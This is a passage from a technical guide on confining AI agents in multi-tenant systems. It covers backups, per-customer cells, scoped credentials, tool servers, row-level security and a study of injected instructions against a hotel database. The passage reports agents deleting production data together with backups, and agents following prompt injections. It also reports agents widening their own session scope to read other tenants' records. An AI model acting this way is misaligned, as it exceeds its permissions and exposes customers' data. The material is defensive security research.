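In each of the better-documented losses, the deletion removed the usual backups along with the data. Grigorev lost the snapshots with the database, PocketOS lost the backups with the volume, and the Australian fund lost its regional copies with the originals. The data was restored because someone else had a copy, or a way to recover it, that the deletion did not reach.

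Jarmak explains the pattern by pointing out that if one credential can delete both a database and its backups, so can a single mistake, even if an architecture diagram shows them as separate boxes. Telling the agent to leave the backups alone doesn't limit what the credential can do. Jarmak concludes that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them.

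The evidence for this advice consists of incident reports, as Jarmak acknowledges, and nobody has run a controlled comparison. But the argument depends very little on how often agents delete things. A company can check whether one credential reaches both the original and the backup. If it does, the backup doesn't protect against whoever holds that credential.

The support company would keep its backups in a separate account, preferably with a different provider, since the provider itself may delete or block an account. A program in that account would collect copies from the production cells, so the working agents would need no credential for it. An agent that needs to know whether last night's backup succeeded can read a status page.

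The company also has to close indirect routes. Jarmak lists several, including a role the agent can take on, a policy it can edit, an administrator's token in a file, and a helper service that will act on its behalf. PocketOS's agent found its token in such a file.

The backup account must keep old versions for longer than damage could go unnoticed. A copy that replicates every change to the original will also replicate a deletion. If an agent corrupts a few records a day and nobody notices for six weeks, 30 days of backups will contain only damaged versions of the first records it touched.

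A backup store also combines data that the other cells keep separate. Anyone who can read the whole store can read all 1,000 customers' records, so the company should restrict reading as tightly as deletion and encrypt each cell's copies with a different key. If data residency rules apply, the company needs a separate store in each region they cover.

### How the lines combine

A company can divide access along several lines at once, such as customer and region. Suppose the support company creates a separate account for each customer in each region. A customer with offices in Germany and India then has two accounts, and an instance answering a ticket from the German office can reach only that customer's German records. A malicious ticket from that office cannot expose the Indian records, and the Indian payment records stay in India.

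The number of accounts depends on how customers are spread across regions. If all 1,000 customers operated in all four regions, the company would need 4,000 accounts. If 900 operate in one region and 100 in two, it needs 1,100. Staging requires more accounts, although a few with invented data can serve every customer.

The company could save work by using separate accounts only for the boundaries where a mistake would be worst, and narrower credentials for the rest. With two environments in each of four regions, it would need eight accounts, plus those for backups. Inside each production account, every group of customers would have its own credentials and data. This protects customers less than giving each group a separate account, because an error in an account's settings can affect every group inside it.

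Adding a boundary can also interrupt more tasks, and never fewer, because a task is interrupted if it crosses any one of the boundaries. If each customer has a separate account for each region, an invoice covering one customer's German and Indian offices has to draw on two accounts.

### Choosing a key by counting crossings

To choose how to divide access, a company can sample past tasks, note which customers, regions and environments each one needed, and count how many tasks would have crossed each possible boundary.

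Suppose the support company examines 1,000 tickets and finds that 940 each concern one customer. Another 30 each concern a parent company and its subsidiary, which are separate customers. Twenty each concern a reseller and several of its clients. The last 10, such as a correction to the price list, concern every customer. The four regions have 400, 300, 200 and 100 customers. Ten of the parent companies are in a different region from their subsidiary, and each reseller works in only one region.

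Counting only the tasks that cross cell boundaries would favour very large cells, since no task crosses a boundary if there is only one cell. The company therefore has to weigh the number of crossing tasks against how many customers each instance can reach. A cautious assumption is that it handles every crossing task with an instance that can reach all 1,000 customers. If a share c of tasks cross and there are n equal cells, a failure that arises from a task then harms an expected share of c + (1 − c)/n of the customers. For the unequal regions, the sum of the squared shares, 0.30, replaces 1/n.

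| Cells | Number of cells | Crossing tasks per 1,000 | Expected share of customers harmed per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per region | 4 | 20 | 31% |
| Groups of 50, assigned at random | 20 | about 58 | 10.5% |
| Groups of 50, related customers together | 20 | 10 | 6.0% |
| The same, with each group inside one region | 20 | 20 | 6.9% |
| One per customer | 1,000 | 60 | 6.1% |

A company that assigns customers to cells at random will separate nearly every parent from its subsidiary. Putting related customers in the same cell removes most of the crossings and cuts the expected harm from 10.5% to 6.0%, without adding any cells. It exposes those customers to each other's tickets, but they already share some of their business. If the law requires each group to stay inside one region, the expected harm rises only to 6.9%.

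Under this assumption, the company gains nothing on average from moving to one cell per customer. Almost all the remaining harm would come from the 60 crossing tasks, which have access to every customer. With n cells, crossing tasks cause as much expected harm as all other tasks combined once they make up 1/(n + 1) of all tasks, which is about 4.8% for 20 cells and 0.1% for 1,000. Smaller cells become more worthwhile if the company can handle crossing tasks without giving one instance access to everything.

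The count should include only what each task needed, which may be less than what the agent opened, since an agent with wide access may look through other customers' records unnecessarily. It also helps to count reading and writing separately. Jarmak recommends designing read and write access independently, and cites one organisation where agents with too narrow a view made decisions from incomplete information. A repair agent may need to read the settings of several regions but change only one. Its write access can then be limited to one cell, although anything it can read may still leak.

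A short sample can miss the rare jobs that cross the most boundaries, such as a yearly price change or the response to a security incident, so the company should add those by hand. If none of 1,000 sampled tickets crosses a boundary, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below the 0.1% threshold for 1,000 cells, the company would need about 3,000 tickets with no crossings.

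## How is an agent held inside one cell?

Once the support company has defined its 20 cells, it has to keep each agent instance inside its own. An instance could get out through a credential that works elsewhere, an open network connection, a shared database, or a helper program with wider access than the agent. The company has to close each of these routes separately.

### One request from start to finish

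Suppose an employee of customer 417, whose records are in cell 9, signs in to the support site to query an invoice.

1. The company's identity provider, the service that checks passwords, issues a token. This is a signed statement of who the user is and which customer they belong to. The company's software checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time before relying on it. Without those checks, an outsider could forge a token naming any customer, and every later step would open that customer's records.
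2. The cell router reads the customer number from the token and sends the request to cell 9. If it took the number from the ticket instead, whoever wrote the ticket could choose the cell.
3. Cell 9 starts a new agent instance in its own virtual machine. If one instance handled many customers' tickets in turn, a malicious ticket could affect the ones after it, and records from earlier tickets would still be in memory.
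4. A service outside the instance issues a credential that opens only customer 417's records and expires after 15 minutes. Otherwise the instance would need a permanent credential for all 50 customers in the cell.
5. The agent asks a tool server, a program that offers it callable functions, for the invoice. The tool server queries the database with the credential from step 4, and the database refuses requests for anyone else's records. A tool server that used a broader credential of its own would be a confused deputy.
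6. When the agent has finished, the cell shuts down the virtual machine and erases its memory, so that the next session finds nothing left over from this one.

The customer number comes from the sign-in token at every step, never from the model, because a hijacked model could supply the wrong one. A mistake at sign-in therefore defeats all the later protections. A ticket that arrives by email has no token, and senders can forge their addresses. The company could let the agent answer such tickets only from public documentation, and ask the sender to sign in for anything else.

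Google Cloud's reference architecture *Multi-tenant agentic AI system*, last reviewed in June 2026, follows nearly the same order. Its tenants are business units of one company, such as a retailer's electronics and home goods divisions. Each has its own agent in its own project. A shared entry point checks the user's identity and device, uses that identity to determine the business unit, and looks up the unit's project in a registry. Inside the project, the agent fetches data through a tool server connected to that unit's data store.

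Google also runs a filter called Model Armor at the entrance and again inside each project, to catch prompt injections and mask personal data. Google says a company can save money by keeping only the filter at the entrance. Dropping the second filter may let more injections through, but the separate projects still limit what a successful one can reach.

### Credentials that open one customer's records

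AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes a sample assistant that serves several clinics from shared infrastructure. Each user's token contains the clinic's identifier. To open stored conversations, the agent's program exchanges its general role for a temporary credential labelled with the service tier, the clinic and the user. The credential expires after 900 seconds and works only for conversations stored under the same labels. For patient records, the database similarly rejects any query for keys that don't belong to the clinic on the credential, even if a bug in the program caused the query.

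This is safer than relying on a filter in the agent's own program, but how safe it is depends on what requests the credential. In the sample, the agent's program requests the credential for stored conversations, and the published policy requires a clinic label but doesn't restrict which clinic the label names. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the agent's virtual machine can obtain the credentials of the agent's role. An outsider who ran code there could therefore request access to another clinic's conversations.

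The sample's tool calls have a similar weakness. The gateway, which stands between the agent and its tools, checks that the user's token is valid and then passes on the clinic label that the agent's program attached. Another rule limits small clinics' access to patient records to business hours, but takes the hour from the agent's request. Both arrangements protect against many ordinary bugs, and the clinic labels also protect against a hijacked model that can only call its tools. If the agent can run code, the company needs a separate service that reads the verified token and issues the credential itself.

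Axonius, a company that keeps inventories of its customers' computer equipment, gives its agent no lasting credential. *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore*, an account by AWS and Axonius engineers republished by HKU SPACE, describes how the Axonius application instead creates a short-lived token for a user when they send a chat message. The application checks the token again before the model runs, and the agent presents the same token whenever it asks the application for data. The application then applies the user's existing permissions.

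This also separates people who work for the same customer, which a customer boundary alone doesn't do. The method doesn't suit a job that runs overnight with no user signed in. AWS advises using separate credentials for work done on a user's behalf and for work the agent does independently.

Microsoft offers several of these options in Foundry, its platform for building agents. In March, Microsoft (2026) listed four ways for an agent to connect to a tool server: a shared key, the agent's own identity, an identity for the whole project, or the user's own access. The shared key is for internal tools that the whole organisation may use. Microsoft assigns an agent identity to each deployed agent rather than to each session, so if the support company deployed one agent for 50 customers, the agent would use the same identity for all of them. To separate customers this way, the company would have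 to deploy an agent for each one.

### A separate machine for each session

While an instance works, its memory and files hold the ticket, the records it has looked up and any credentials it has. AWS's AgentCore Runtime, a service for running agents, puts each session in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor capacity, memory and files. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service shuts the machine down and wipes its memory when the session stops. By default, a session stops after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total.

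In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a similar arrangement for agents hosted in Foundry. It stressed that the sessions are separated by a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Containers, a lighter alternative, usually share one operating system, so a flaw in that system can expose every container on the computer.

Files can remain after the machine shuts down. Foundry saves a session's files for up to 30 days and restores them if someone resumes the session. AWS customers can also choose to keep files between restarts. Both services run each tenant's sessions separately from other tenants' sessions, but a harmful file from a hijacked session may still be there when that session resumes. The support company could avoid this by starting a new session without saved files for each ticket.

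A separate machine also gives little protection if the wrong person can get into it. AWS doesn't check that a session belongs to the user who asks for it. If the support company's server accepts a session number from the user's browser, one signed-in customer could end up in another's session. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* advises companies to keep their own record of which sessions belong to which user, and never to accept the number from the browser. For greater security, it recommends using a different identity to call the agent for each user or tenant, so that the permission system can block the wrong caller.

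That guidance also covers a second way of running agents on AWS, on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's own account, each of which can host several agents. According to AWS, agents on the same machine share its files, which is useful when they work together on a task. But any code on the machine can read every agent's credentials. If the support company ran the agents for cells 9 and 10 on one such machine, a hijacked agent in cell 9 could use cell 10's credential, even if the two agents had separate roles.

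### Limits on network connections

Credentials limit what an instance can open, and network rules limit where it can connect. Without network rules, a hijacked instance could use its own credentials to read customer 417's records and then send them to an outsider's server. It could also try a credential it had found in a file, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's data did.

Axonius places each agent's network connection inside that customer's private network. The agent can reach the customer's copy of the application but has no route to another customer's data. In Microsoft's sandboxes for Azure Container Apps, outbound calls go through a proxy that rejects any host not on an approved list. InfoQ (2026) reports that the proxy does so even if the policy inside the agent's process allows the call. This matters because an outsider who controls the process may be able to change its settings.

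A list of approved hosts can still be too broad. A cloud storage service may use the same address for thousands of customers, including an attacker. AWS advises companies to restrict a private connection to particular storage buckets, its name for containers of files.

Incoming connections need limits as well. AWS explains that, by default, an agent on AgentCore Runtime has an address that anyone on the internet can contact, although callers still need valid credentials. Some companies put a gateway in front of the agent to check requests. They must then make the agent refuse any call that did not come through the gateway, or callers can bypass its checks.

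### Stored memory

Many agents keep a memory of past conversations that outlasts the virtual machine. The AWS clinic assistant stores each conversation under a name made from the tier, clinic and user. In Foundry's basic configuration, Microsoft keeps agents' messages and files in storage that many companies share, and software rules separate each company's data. A company can supply its own storage instead.

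Microsoft's *Implement tenant context propagation and data isolation* gives sample code for a shared database, Azure Cosmos DB, which stores each tenant's records in a separate partition. The code reads the tenant's identity from the user's verified token and names that tenant's partition in every query. If a programmer forgets to filter a query by tenant, the database still returns only that tenant's records.

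This protects against a forgotten filter, but Microsoft's claim that the database enforces isolation even if the application fails is too broad. The sample program uses a single credential that opens every partition, so if it names the wrong tenant, the database will return that tenant's records. A credential restricted to one tenant, as in the AWS patient database, would stop this mistake too.

### Document search and the shared model

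Agents often search a store of documents and add the best matches to the text they give the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Search programs rank documents by relevance, regardless of who is permitted to see them. If two customers have similar contracts, a question from one may bring up the other's contract.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, propose checking permission as part of the search. For a query q from user u, the search may return a document d only if

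relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the company's access policy. The system labels each document with its owner when someone adds it to the store, and the policy compares that label with the user's verified identity.

Arceo and Narsing tested this with three invented tenants, in finance, engineering and law, with 100 documents each. In each configuration, they ran 300 queries in which one tenant's users asked for another tenant's documents. Without the permission check, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one passage the user had no right to see, while none did with the check.

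They also sent 90 prompt injections, such as instructions to ignore the rules or claims to be someone else. Without the check, 62% retrieved another tenant's data when the server ran the agent, and 80% did when the user's own software ran it. With the check, none succeeded. Zero successes in 90 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but a better reason for confidence is that the check depends on who the user is, so nothing written in the query can change its result.

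| Measurement | Without permission check | With permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for another tenant's documents that leaked data | 98–100% | 0% |
| Injections that leaked data, agent run by user's software | 72 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Injections that leaked data, agent run by server | 56 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. Running the agent on the server added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at busy times. Arceo and Narsing still recommend running it there when tenants do not trust one another. The check worked equally well in the user's software, but an attacker who controls that software can skip it.

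Some search programs cannot check permissions while they search. They fetch the best matches from everyone's documents and then discard the forbidden ones, which is safe but may leave almost nothing. In the tests, this method found all the relevant passages in a store of 100, a tenth of them in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. A company with 1,000 customers in one store would need a search program that applies the tenant filter first. A separate, smaller store for each cell would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

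Arceo and Narsing argue that all tenants can safely use the same model if the permission check works. A model that the company doesn't train on customers' data can draw only on its original training and the text of the current request. Giving every tenant a separate copy of every model requires N × M deployments for N tenants and M models, while sharing requires only M. For the support company's 20 cells and, say, three models, sharing requires three deployments instead of 60.

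The argument holds only if sign-in and ownership labels are correct and no attacker controls the server. The leakage tests covered reading documents but not tools that change data, such as one that issues refunds, so the company still needs the restricted credentials described above.

This justification for sharing a model no longer holds if the company trains the model on its customers' records. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions* advises treating a model as about as sensitive as its training data. If that data is sensitive, the guide recommends training a separate model for each tenant on only that tenant's data.

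Sharing a model can also let one tenant slow down the others. Google recommends limiting each tenant's use of a shared model, because all tenants draw on one allowance and the model rejects requests once that allowance is used up. If each project has its own connection to the model, a tenant can exhaust only its own allowance, but the company loses some of the savings from sharing.

### Local and shared tool servers

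Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In one of the two deployments Google Cloud compares, a local tool server runs inside one tenant's project and connects only to that tenant's data. The project's permissions enforce this limit, so the server doesn't have to identify which tenant each request comes from. Google recommends this for sensitive or regulated data, but each extra server adds maintenance work.

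A shared tool server runs in a central project and serves everyone. One team can maintain it, but the agent has to pass the user's identity securely, and the server has to check that user's permissions on every request. Google recommends shared servers for common company systems, such as expense reports, human resources and internal knowledge bases. Some of those systems hold very sensitive data, and a mistake in a shared server's checks can expose every tenant's data.

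A shared tool server is safer if it doesn't hold a broad credential. In AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, the server receives the tenant's identity with each request and uses it to obtain a credential for only that tenant's resources. If the server requests another tenant's record, the data store can reject the request. The server could still obtain a credential for the wrong tenant, so the identity has to come from the verified token.

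Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* recommends putting one programming interface in front of all tenant data and preventing other code from querying the stores directly. Engineers can then test the access rules in one place, and the interface can record every request. The support company could run a separate copy of this interface in each cell. It might then share only the tool server for its public product manuals across cells, since a leak there would do no harm.

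### Logs

Logs can help a company notice when an agent has left its cell, though they do not keep it inside. The AWS clinic assistant marks its log entries with the clinic and user. AWS's CloudTrail service records the caller's identity and the session number whenever someone calls an agent, so a company can look for callers who enter a session that someone else started.

Google's design gathers the logs from every project in one central project. These logs may contain customers' messages and records, so an agent that could read them could see data from every cell. Agents should be able to write log entries but not read the central collection. AWS warns that an agent with administrator rights on its own machine can stop the programs that collect its logs, so the company also needs records made outside that machine, for example by the gateway or the database.

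### Permission ceilings

Suppose an engineer who is moving data between cells gives cell 9's role access to every customer's storage, and forgets to remove it. A permission ceiling limits the damage from this sort of mistake. It is a rule set outside the cell that fixes the most its identities can ever do, whatever their roles grant. The cloud provider allows an action only if both agree:

effective permissions = permissions the role grants ∩ permissions the ceiling allows.

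The role now covers 1,000 customers and the ceiling covers 50, so the agent can still reach only 50.

Google Cloud calls its version a principal access boundary policy, where a principal is any identity that can make requests. In Google's reference architecture, this policy keeps an agent in one business unit's project from reaching another unit's resources. The architecture also has a service perimeter around the whole organisation, which is meant to stop data leaving but does not separate the business units inside. A company that set up the perimeter without the boundary policies would have no upper limit on access to keep each agent inside its own cell.

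AWS offers service control policies, which set limits for whole accounts, and permission boundaries, which set them for individual users and roles. AWS notes that, for agents on ordinary virtual machines, service control policies do not apply to the role it uses to clean up resources.

An explicit denial has a similar effect, because on AWS it overrides every permission that would allow the same action. AWS's 2026 post *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes two invented companies that share one agent. A retailer may call the agent from anywhere, but a healthcare company wants its staff to call it only from its own private network. The provider attaches rules to the agent itself. One allows the healthcare company's role to call the agent, and another denies any call that role makes from outside the private network. The denial still applies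 if someone later gives the role wider permissions.

These rules control who can call the agent, but they don't limit what it can open afterwards. If the shared agent's own role covers both companies' data, a malicious message from the retailer could still get it to open the healthcare company's records. The agent therefore needs restricted credentials as well.

The rules are also easy to get wrong. Saving a new policy replaces the entire old one, so an engineer who adds a third tenant and leaves out the denial deletes it. One of the sample policies in the AWS post gives the wrong account number for the agent's endpoint, the address that callers use. That error would keep the retailer out, and the retailer would presumably complain, but if the denial were missing, everything would appear to work.

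Ceilings set by a cloud provider apply only to its own services, so they do not limit a key for an outside payment company. Anyone who has that key can use it. The support company should ask the payment company for a separate key for each cell, or keep the key in a service that the agent can call without being able to read the key. No agent should have permission to change its own ceiling.

### Separate copies, a shared copy or a mixture

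Engineers call these designs silo, pool and bridge. In a silo, each tenant has its own copy of the agent. In a pool, all tenants share one copy, and rules keep their data apart. A bridge combines separate and shared parts.

The silo suits Axonius, which already ran a separate private network, database and set of servers for each of its hundreds of customers, and whose customers' security data was too sensitive to mix. A dedicated agent fitted into each of those environments. AWS's permission system controls who may call each agent, so the agent's code doesn't have to sort requests by customer. Different customers can also run different versions. Some parts are still shared, including the model service. The number of copies can also become a problem, because AWS allows 1,000 agents per account unless a company asks for more. With a copy for each customer, the support company would be exactly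 at that limit.

The pool works best for a large number of small customers. A new customer can start at once because there is nothing to build, and one update fixes a security flaw for everyone. In the simplest pools, separation depends entirely on the application's code, which the account of the Axonius project lists as a disadvantage. In the AWS clinic assistant, the database also checks the clinic named on the credential, so some bugs in the application do not expose another clinic's patient data.

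One kind of bridge shares the agent but puts a gateway in front of its tools. Before each tool call, the gateway reads the user's token and exchanges it for a temporary credential for that tenant. It then applies fixed rules about which users may call which tools. If a bug in the agent sends a request to the wrong tenant, the gateway can still block it. According to the Axonius account, this design provides two independent safeguards but has many more parts to configure than either of the others. Microsoft describes another mixture, in which a company that reviews customers' code runs general checks on shared agents but keeps each customer's code and reports in separate storage.

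The support company's 20 cells also mix silos and pools. Each cell is a silo for 50 customers, who form a pool inside it. A temporary credential normally limits an instance to one customer, and if that fails, the ceiling limits it to the cell's 50. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules inside a pool fail in one hijacking out of ten and the boundaries between silos always hold.

| Design | Customers exposed if pool rules hold | Customers exposed if they fail | Expected number per hijacking |
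|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 |
| 20 cells of 50, each a pool | 1 | 50 | 5.9 |
| A silo for each customer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from one pool to 20 cells removes about 95% of the expected exposure. Moving from 20 cells to 1,000 silos removes most of the rest, but requires 50 times as many environments. For highly regulated data, such as medical or financial records, Microsoft recommends separate agents for each tenant, or at least separate storage for the sensitive data. The support company could give its few hospital customers a silo each and leave the others in groups of 50.

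## Why is it not enough to check the customer named in a tool call?

In the invoice request described above, the customer number comes from the sign-in token at every step. On many tool servers, the caller instead names a customer, and the server checks whether the user may see that customer's records. This works well when an ordinary program makes the call, because the program's code fixes which customer it names. But a language model chooses the name based on whatever it has read, so a prompt injection can change it. The check still passes for any customer the user may see, so an agent working on a ticket about one customer can reach the records of all the others the user has access to.

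An agent working for an employee of customer 417 can expose only that customer's records, but an agent working for a reseller who manages 30 clients from one login can expose the records of all 30. Suppose the reseller's agent is answering a ticket about client 417, and a line in an attachment leads it to request client 302's invoices. The server confirms that the reseller may access client 302's records and returns the invoices. No component has malfunctioned, and the log shows an authorised request.

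Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied this problem in a live hotel-management system, where each hotel is a tenant. Most of them work for Fandaqah, the Saudi company that runs it. They describe what an agent acting for user u can reach as

reach(u) = ⋃ records(t), for every tenant t in E(u),

where E(u) is the user's entitlement and ⋃ means all those records taken together. A few users can account for most of the exposure. If 95 sessions in 100 belong to people with one customer and five belong to resellers with 30, the average reach is 2.45 customers, and the resellers account for 61% of it. The hotel system has the same pattern, since most users have access to a few hotels but the operators of large portfolios have many.

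### What makes a deputy stochastic

The agent in this example is a confused deputy, but harder to repair than Hardy's compiler. Baig and colleagues call a deputy stochastic, meaning partly random, when it meets three conditions:

- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it chooses which part to use.
- Its choice may differ when the input is the same, and nothing guarantees that the choice is right.
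- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel.

An agent can't be reliably taught to check whose instruction it is following, because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. Testing can't certify that it will check either, since the model's output varies from run to run. A thousand trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 30 failures a month at 10,000 tickets a month. Baig and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model does, and ask which limits would still hold.

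### Five rules for the tool server

Their design has five rules, which they call invariants because they should hold whatever the model does.

1. No tool has an argument that selects a tenant. An agent can ask for reservations by status and date, but it cannot name a hotel.
2. The scope, meaning the set of tenants a session may reach, comes only from a credential that the identity provider has signed. The gateway discards any other claim about identity that arrives with the request.
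3. A layer below the tools applies the tenant filter, so a programmer who writes a new tool cannot forget it.
4. The filter covers every table that a query uses, including tables joined to the main one.
5. A single function removes unneeded personal details from every result. It masks phone numbers and email addresses and cuts dates of birth to the year, but leaves guests' names because the front desk needs them.

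Some products already support the first two. Google's *AuthServices*, part of the documentation for its database tool server, describes "authenticated parameters", which replace a tool argument with a value from the user's identity token. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows the same feature taking the tenant number from the token.

Reading the credential also requires care. During development, the hotel system's software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so several group names that looked different to an administrator would have given access to the same hotel. The software now accepts only the digits 0 to 9.

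Baig and colleagues argue that, under these rules, an agent can return only records belonging to tenants in E(u). This is the same set of records as in the formula above, and a correct check on a tenant argument already enforces that limit in principle. The rules make the limit more likely to hold in practice because they protect against forgotten filters, unfiltered joins and false claims about identity, but they don't by themselves restrict the reseller's agent to client 417.

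For that, the session's scope has to contain only client 417. Baig and colleagues allow a separate tool for choosing one of the hotels the user is entitled to access, but a hijacked agent that can call this tool can change the choice. It is safer for the reseller to pick the client in the application before the agent starts, although a task that needs several clients will then need a different setup.

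The argument also holds only if administrators grant users the right hotels and every program reaches the database through the filter, and the rules don't guarantee either condition. Baig and colleagues haven't formally proved that their software follows the rules everywhere. They rely on tests, including one that queried every permitted table for one real user and found no records outside that user's entitlement.

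### Filtering rows inside the database

If each tool applies its own filter, there are many places to forget it. A company with 40 tools and 25 tables could have up to 1,000 combinations of tool and table. A query with a missing filter usually produces no error and returns data that the filter should have excluded.

Many databases can apply the filter themselves through a feature called row-level security. An engineer attaches a rule to a table, and the database adds that rule to every query. A tool can then query all invoices and receive only customer 417's. Engineers at Oracle demonstrated this with expense claims, where the same prompt, tool and query returned different rows depending on who had signed in. They also warn that if every request uses one privileged database account, the database cannot identify which user sent it.

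In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these rules never apply to administrators with full rights or to accounts with special permission to bypass them. They don't apply to a table's owner either, unless the owner chooses otherwise. A tool server should therefore connect through an ordinary account that owns none of the tables.

The database must also be given the right tenant. Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents* describes a service that sets the tenant's attributes before running any query the agent has written, but leaves the customer responsible for supplying them correctly. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), a database vendor's case for row-level security, claims that the filter holds even when an agent has been persuaded to call a tool with arguments chosen by an attacker.

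The sample code in the same article doesn't support that claim. Its function for reading an agent's memories takes the tenant number as an argument and uses it to set the database's scope. If a developer lets the model fill in the argument, the database will filter for whichever tenant the model names. The developer can avoid this by taking the tenant number from the verified token.

The hotel system runs on MySQL, which has no built-in row-level security. Baig and colleagues describe two substitutes. The stronger one lets the tool server's account read only views, which are saved queries that already include the tenant filter, and the database rejects the account's direct queries to the underlying tables. The weaker one requires every query to pass through one application module, which adds the filter and rejects queries written any other way. This catches a forgotten filter, but code that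 opens its own database connection can read every hotel's records.

The live system uses the weaker method because the stronger one requires changes to the production database. Baig and colleagues tried the stronger one only on a local copy. An automated check of the live system's code found no tool that bypassed the module. MySQL has a further weakness because a program can change the scope after the connection has opened. SQL Server can lock such a value, according to Microsoft's *sp_set_session_context (Transact-SQL)*.

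A filter can also hide too much. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so the filter excluded them for everyone. An agent that added up such a table could report a total far too low, with no sign of an error.

### How a joined table leaks

Databases usually keep different kinds of information in separate tables and join them when a query needs more than one. A filter on one table doesn't automatically cover the others.

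Suppose hotels A and B have different owners but share a guest registry. A guest stays at hotel A, which creates record 52 with the guest's name and phone number. The guest later books a room at hotel B.

| Table | Record | Hotel | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservations | 901 | B | Arrival date, guest number 52 |
| Guests | 52 | A | Name, phone number, email address |

An agent working for hotel B asks for the hotel's bookings with the guests' details. The filter on the reservations table correctly selects booking 901. The database then uses the guest number to look up record 52 and adds the phone number that hotel A collected. Filtering the guest table too would prevent this, but hotel B's agent would then lose the details of a guest who is arriving. The hotels would need separate guest records to get both privacy and a useful answer.

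Baig and colleagues measured how often links between tables crossed from one hotel to another. The worst was a link to the shared guest registry, where 15.72% of rows crossed. Every crossing record they inspected had a name and a phone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows. About two fifths of the links they audited crossed at least once. These rates describe one company's database, but the gap between two links from the same table is a good reason to check every link rather than a sample.

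The old logs would not have shown such a leak. They recorded only the first table in a query, so a query that also read guest records looked like one that read only reservations. In the new design, a programmer has to declare each join, and the software then adds the filter to both tables and records both in the log.

### What agents did with and without a tenant argument

To find out how much the tenant argument matters, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agent worked on a task for one hotel, on behalf of a user entitled to three. It had no database credentials of its own, and the tool server came in three versions:

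- In the first version, the agent named a hotel, and the server checked it against the user's entitlement.
- The second had no hotel argument, and the server took the hotel from the session.
- The third was the same as the first, but the agent also had a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's records.

Some trials used a routine task as a control. Others added a plausible business request, such as a comparison with another hotel. The rest contained an injected instruction, either presented as an official directive or hidden in a guest note. Baig and colleagues counted a leak whenever the server's log showed records from a hotel other than the one the agent was working on. They didn't rely on what the agent said it had done. The table gives the leaks in trials with the plausible business request.

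| Model | Hotel argument | No hotel argument | Hotel argument and prompt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not run |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not run |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

When the tool call included a hotel argument, agents tried to read another hotel's records in 26 of the 41 trials, and the server allowed it every time. The other 15 trials all involved GPT-5.6 models, which didn't try. The check was no stronger in those trials, since the server would have accepted the call.

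With the argument removed, no call through the tool returned another hotel's records. But the agent still returned such records in 12 of the 56 trials, because the test kept the scope where the agent could change it. Removing the argument therefore protects the other hotels only if the agent cannot change the scope, which is why the second rule requires a signed credential. Baig and colleagues sent the live server seven requests with missing, expired or altered credentials, and it rejected them all. They did not send a request with a valid credential for comparison.

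The totals of 26 in 41 and 12 in 56 come from different mixes of models, so they shouldn't be compared as failure rates for the same agents. Gemini, which behaved very differently from the others, accounted for 13 of the 56 trials without the argument but only three of the 41 with it. Most of the groups are also small, and two models each had only one trial in each version they ran.

A stronger objection to calling the 26 cases leaks is that the user was entitled to see all three hotels and had asked for the comparison, so the agent may have done exactly what the user wanted. The trials do show that the server cannot distinguish a comparison the user wants from one prompted by an outsider's text. They don't show records reaching someone with no right to them, but that could happen when the agent can pass on what it reads, for example by replying to the person who sent the ticket.

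### How much depended on the model

The models differed even more in how they responded to injected instructions. When the hotel argument was available, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini each followed the false instruction in all 18 trials, while Claude followed it in none of 13 and the GPT-5.6 models in none of 15. The instruction hidden in a guest note misled Gemini in nine of 18 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in none of 18.

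A model's resistance to one kind of text is weak evidence that it will resist another. Claude refused all 26 injected instructions but followed every plausible business request. Resistance can also change between model versions, as it did between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6, so a company that changes its model may change its risk without altering its own code. The injected instructions led to no leaks in 108 trials of the other two versions of the tool server.

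Baig and colleagues first suspected that agents got around the tool because they had a shell, a program for running commands on the computer. To test this, the researchers ran Claude 15 times with only the tools and 15 times with a shell and file access added, keeping everything else the same. Claude leaked nothing in any of the trials.

An agent needs some access beyond its tools to change its own scope, but the test suggests that access alone doesn't make it do so. The evidence is limited, because 15 trials without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of up to about 20%. The test also used a model that had never altered its scope in the earlier trials, so it is weak evidence of how Gemini would behave without a shell. Removing unneeded access is still the safer choice, because a company can remove the shell but cannot be sure how its next model will behave.

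### Why zero leaks under a prompt rule means less

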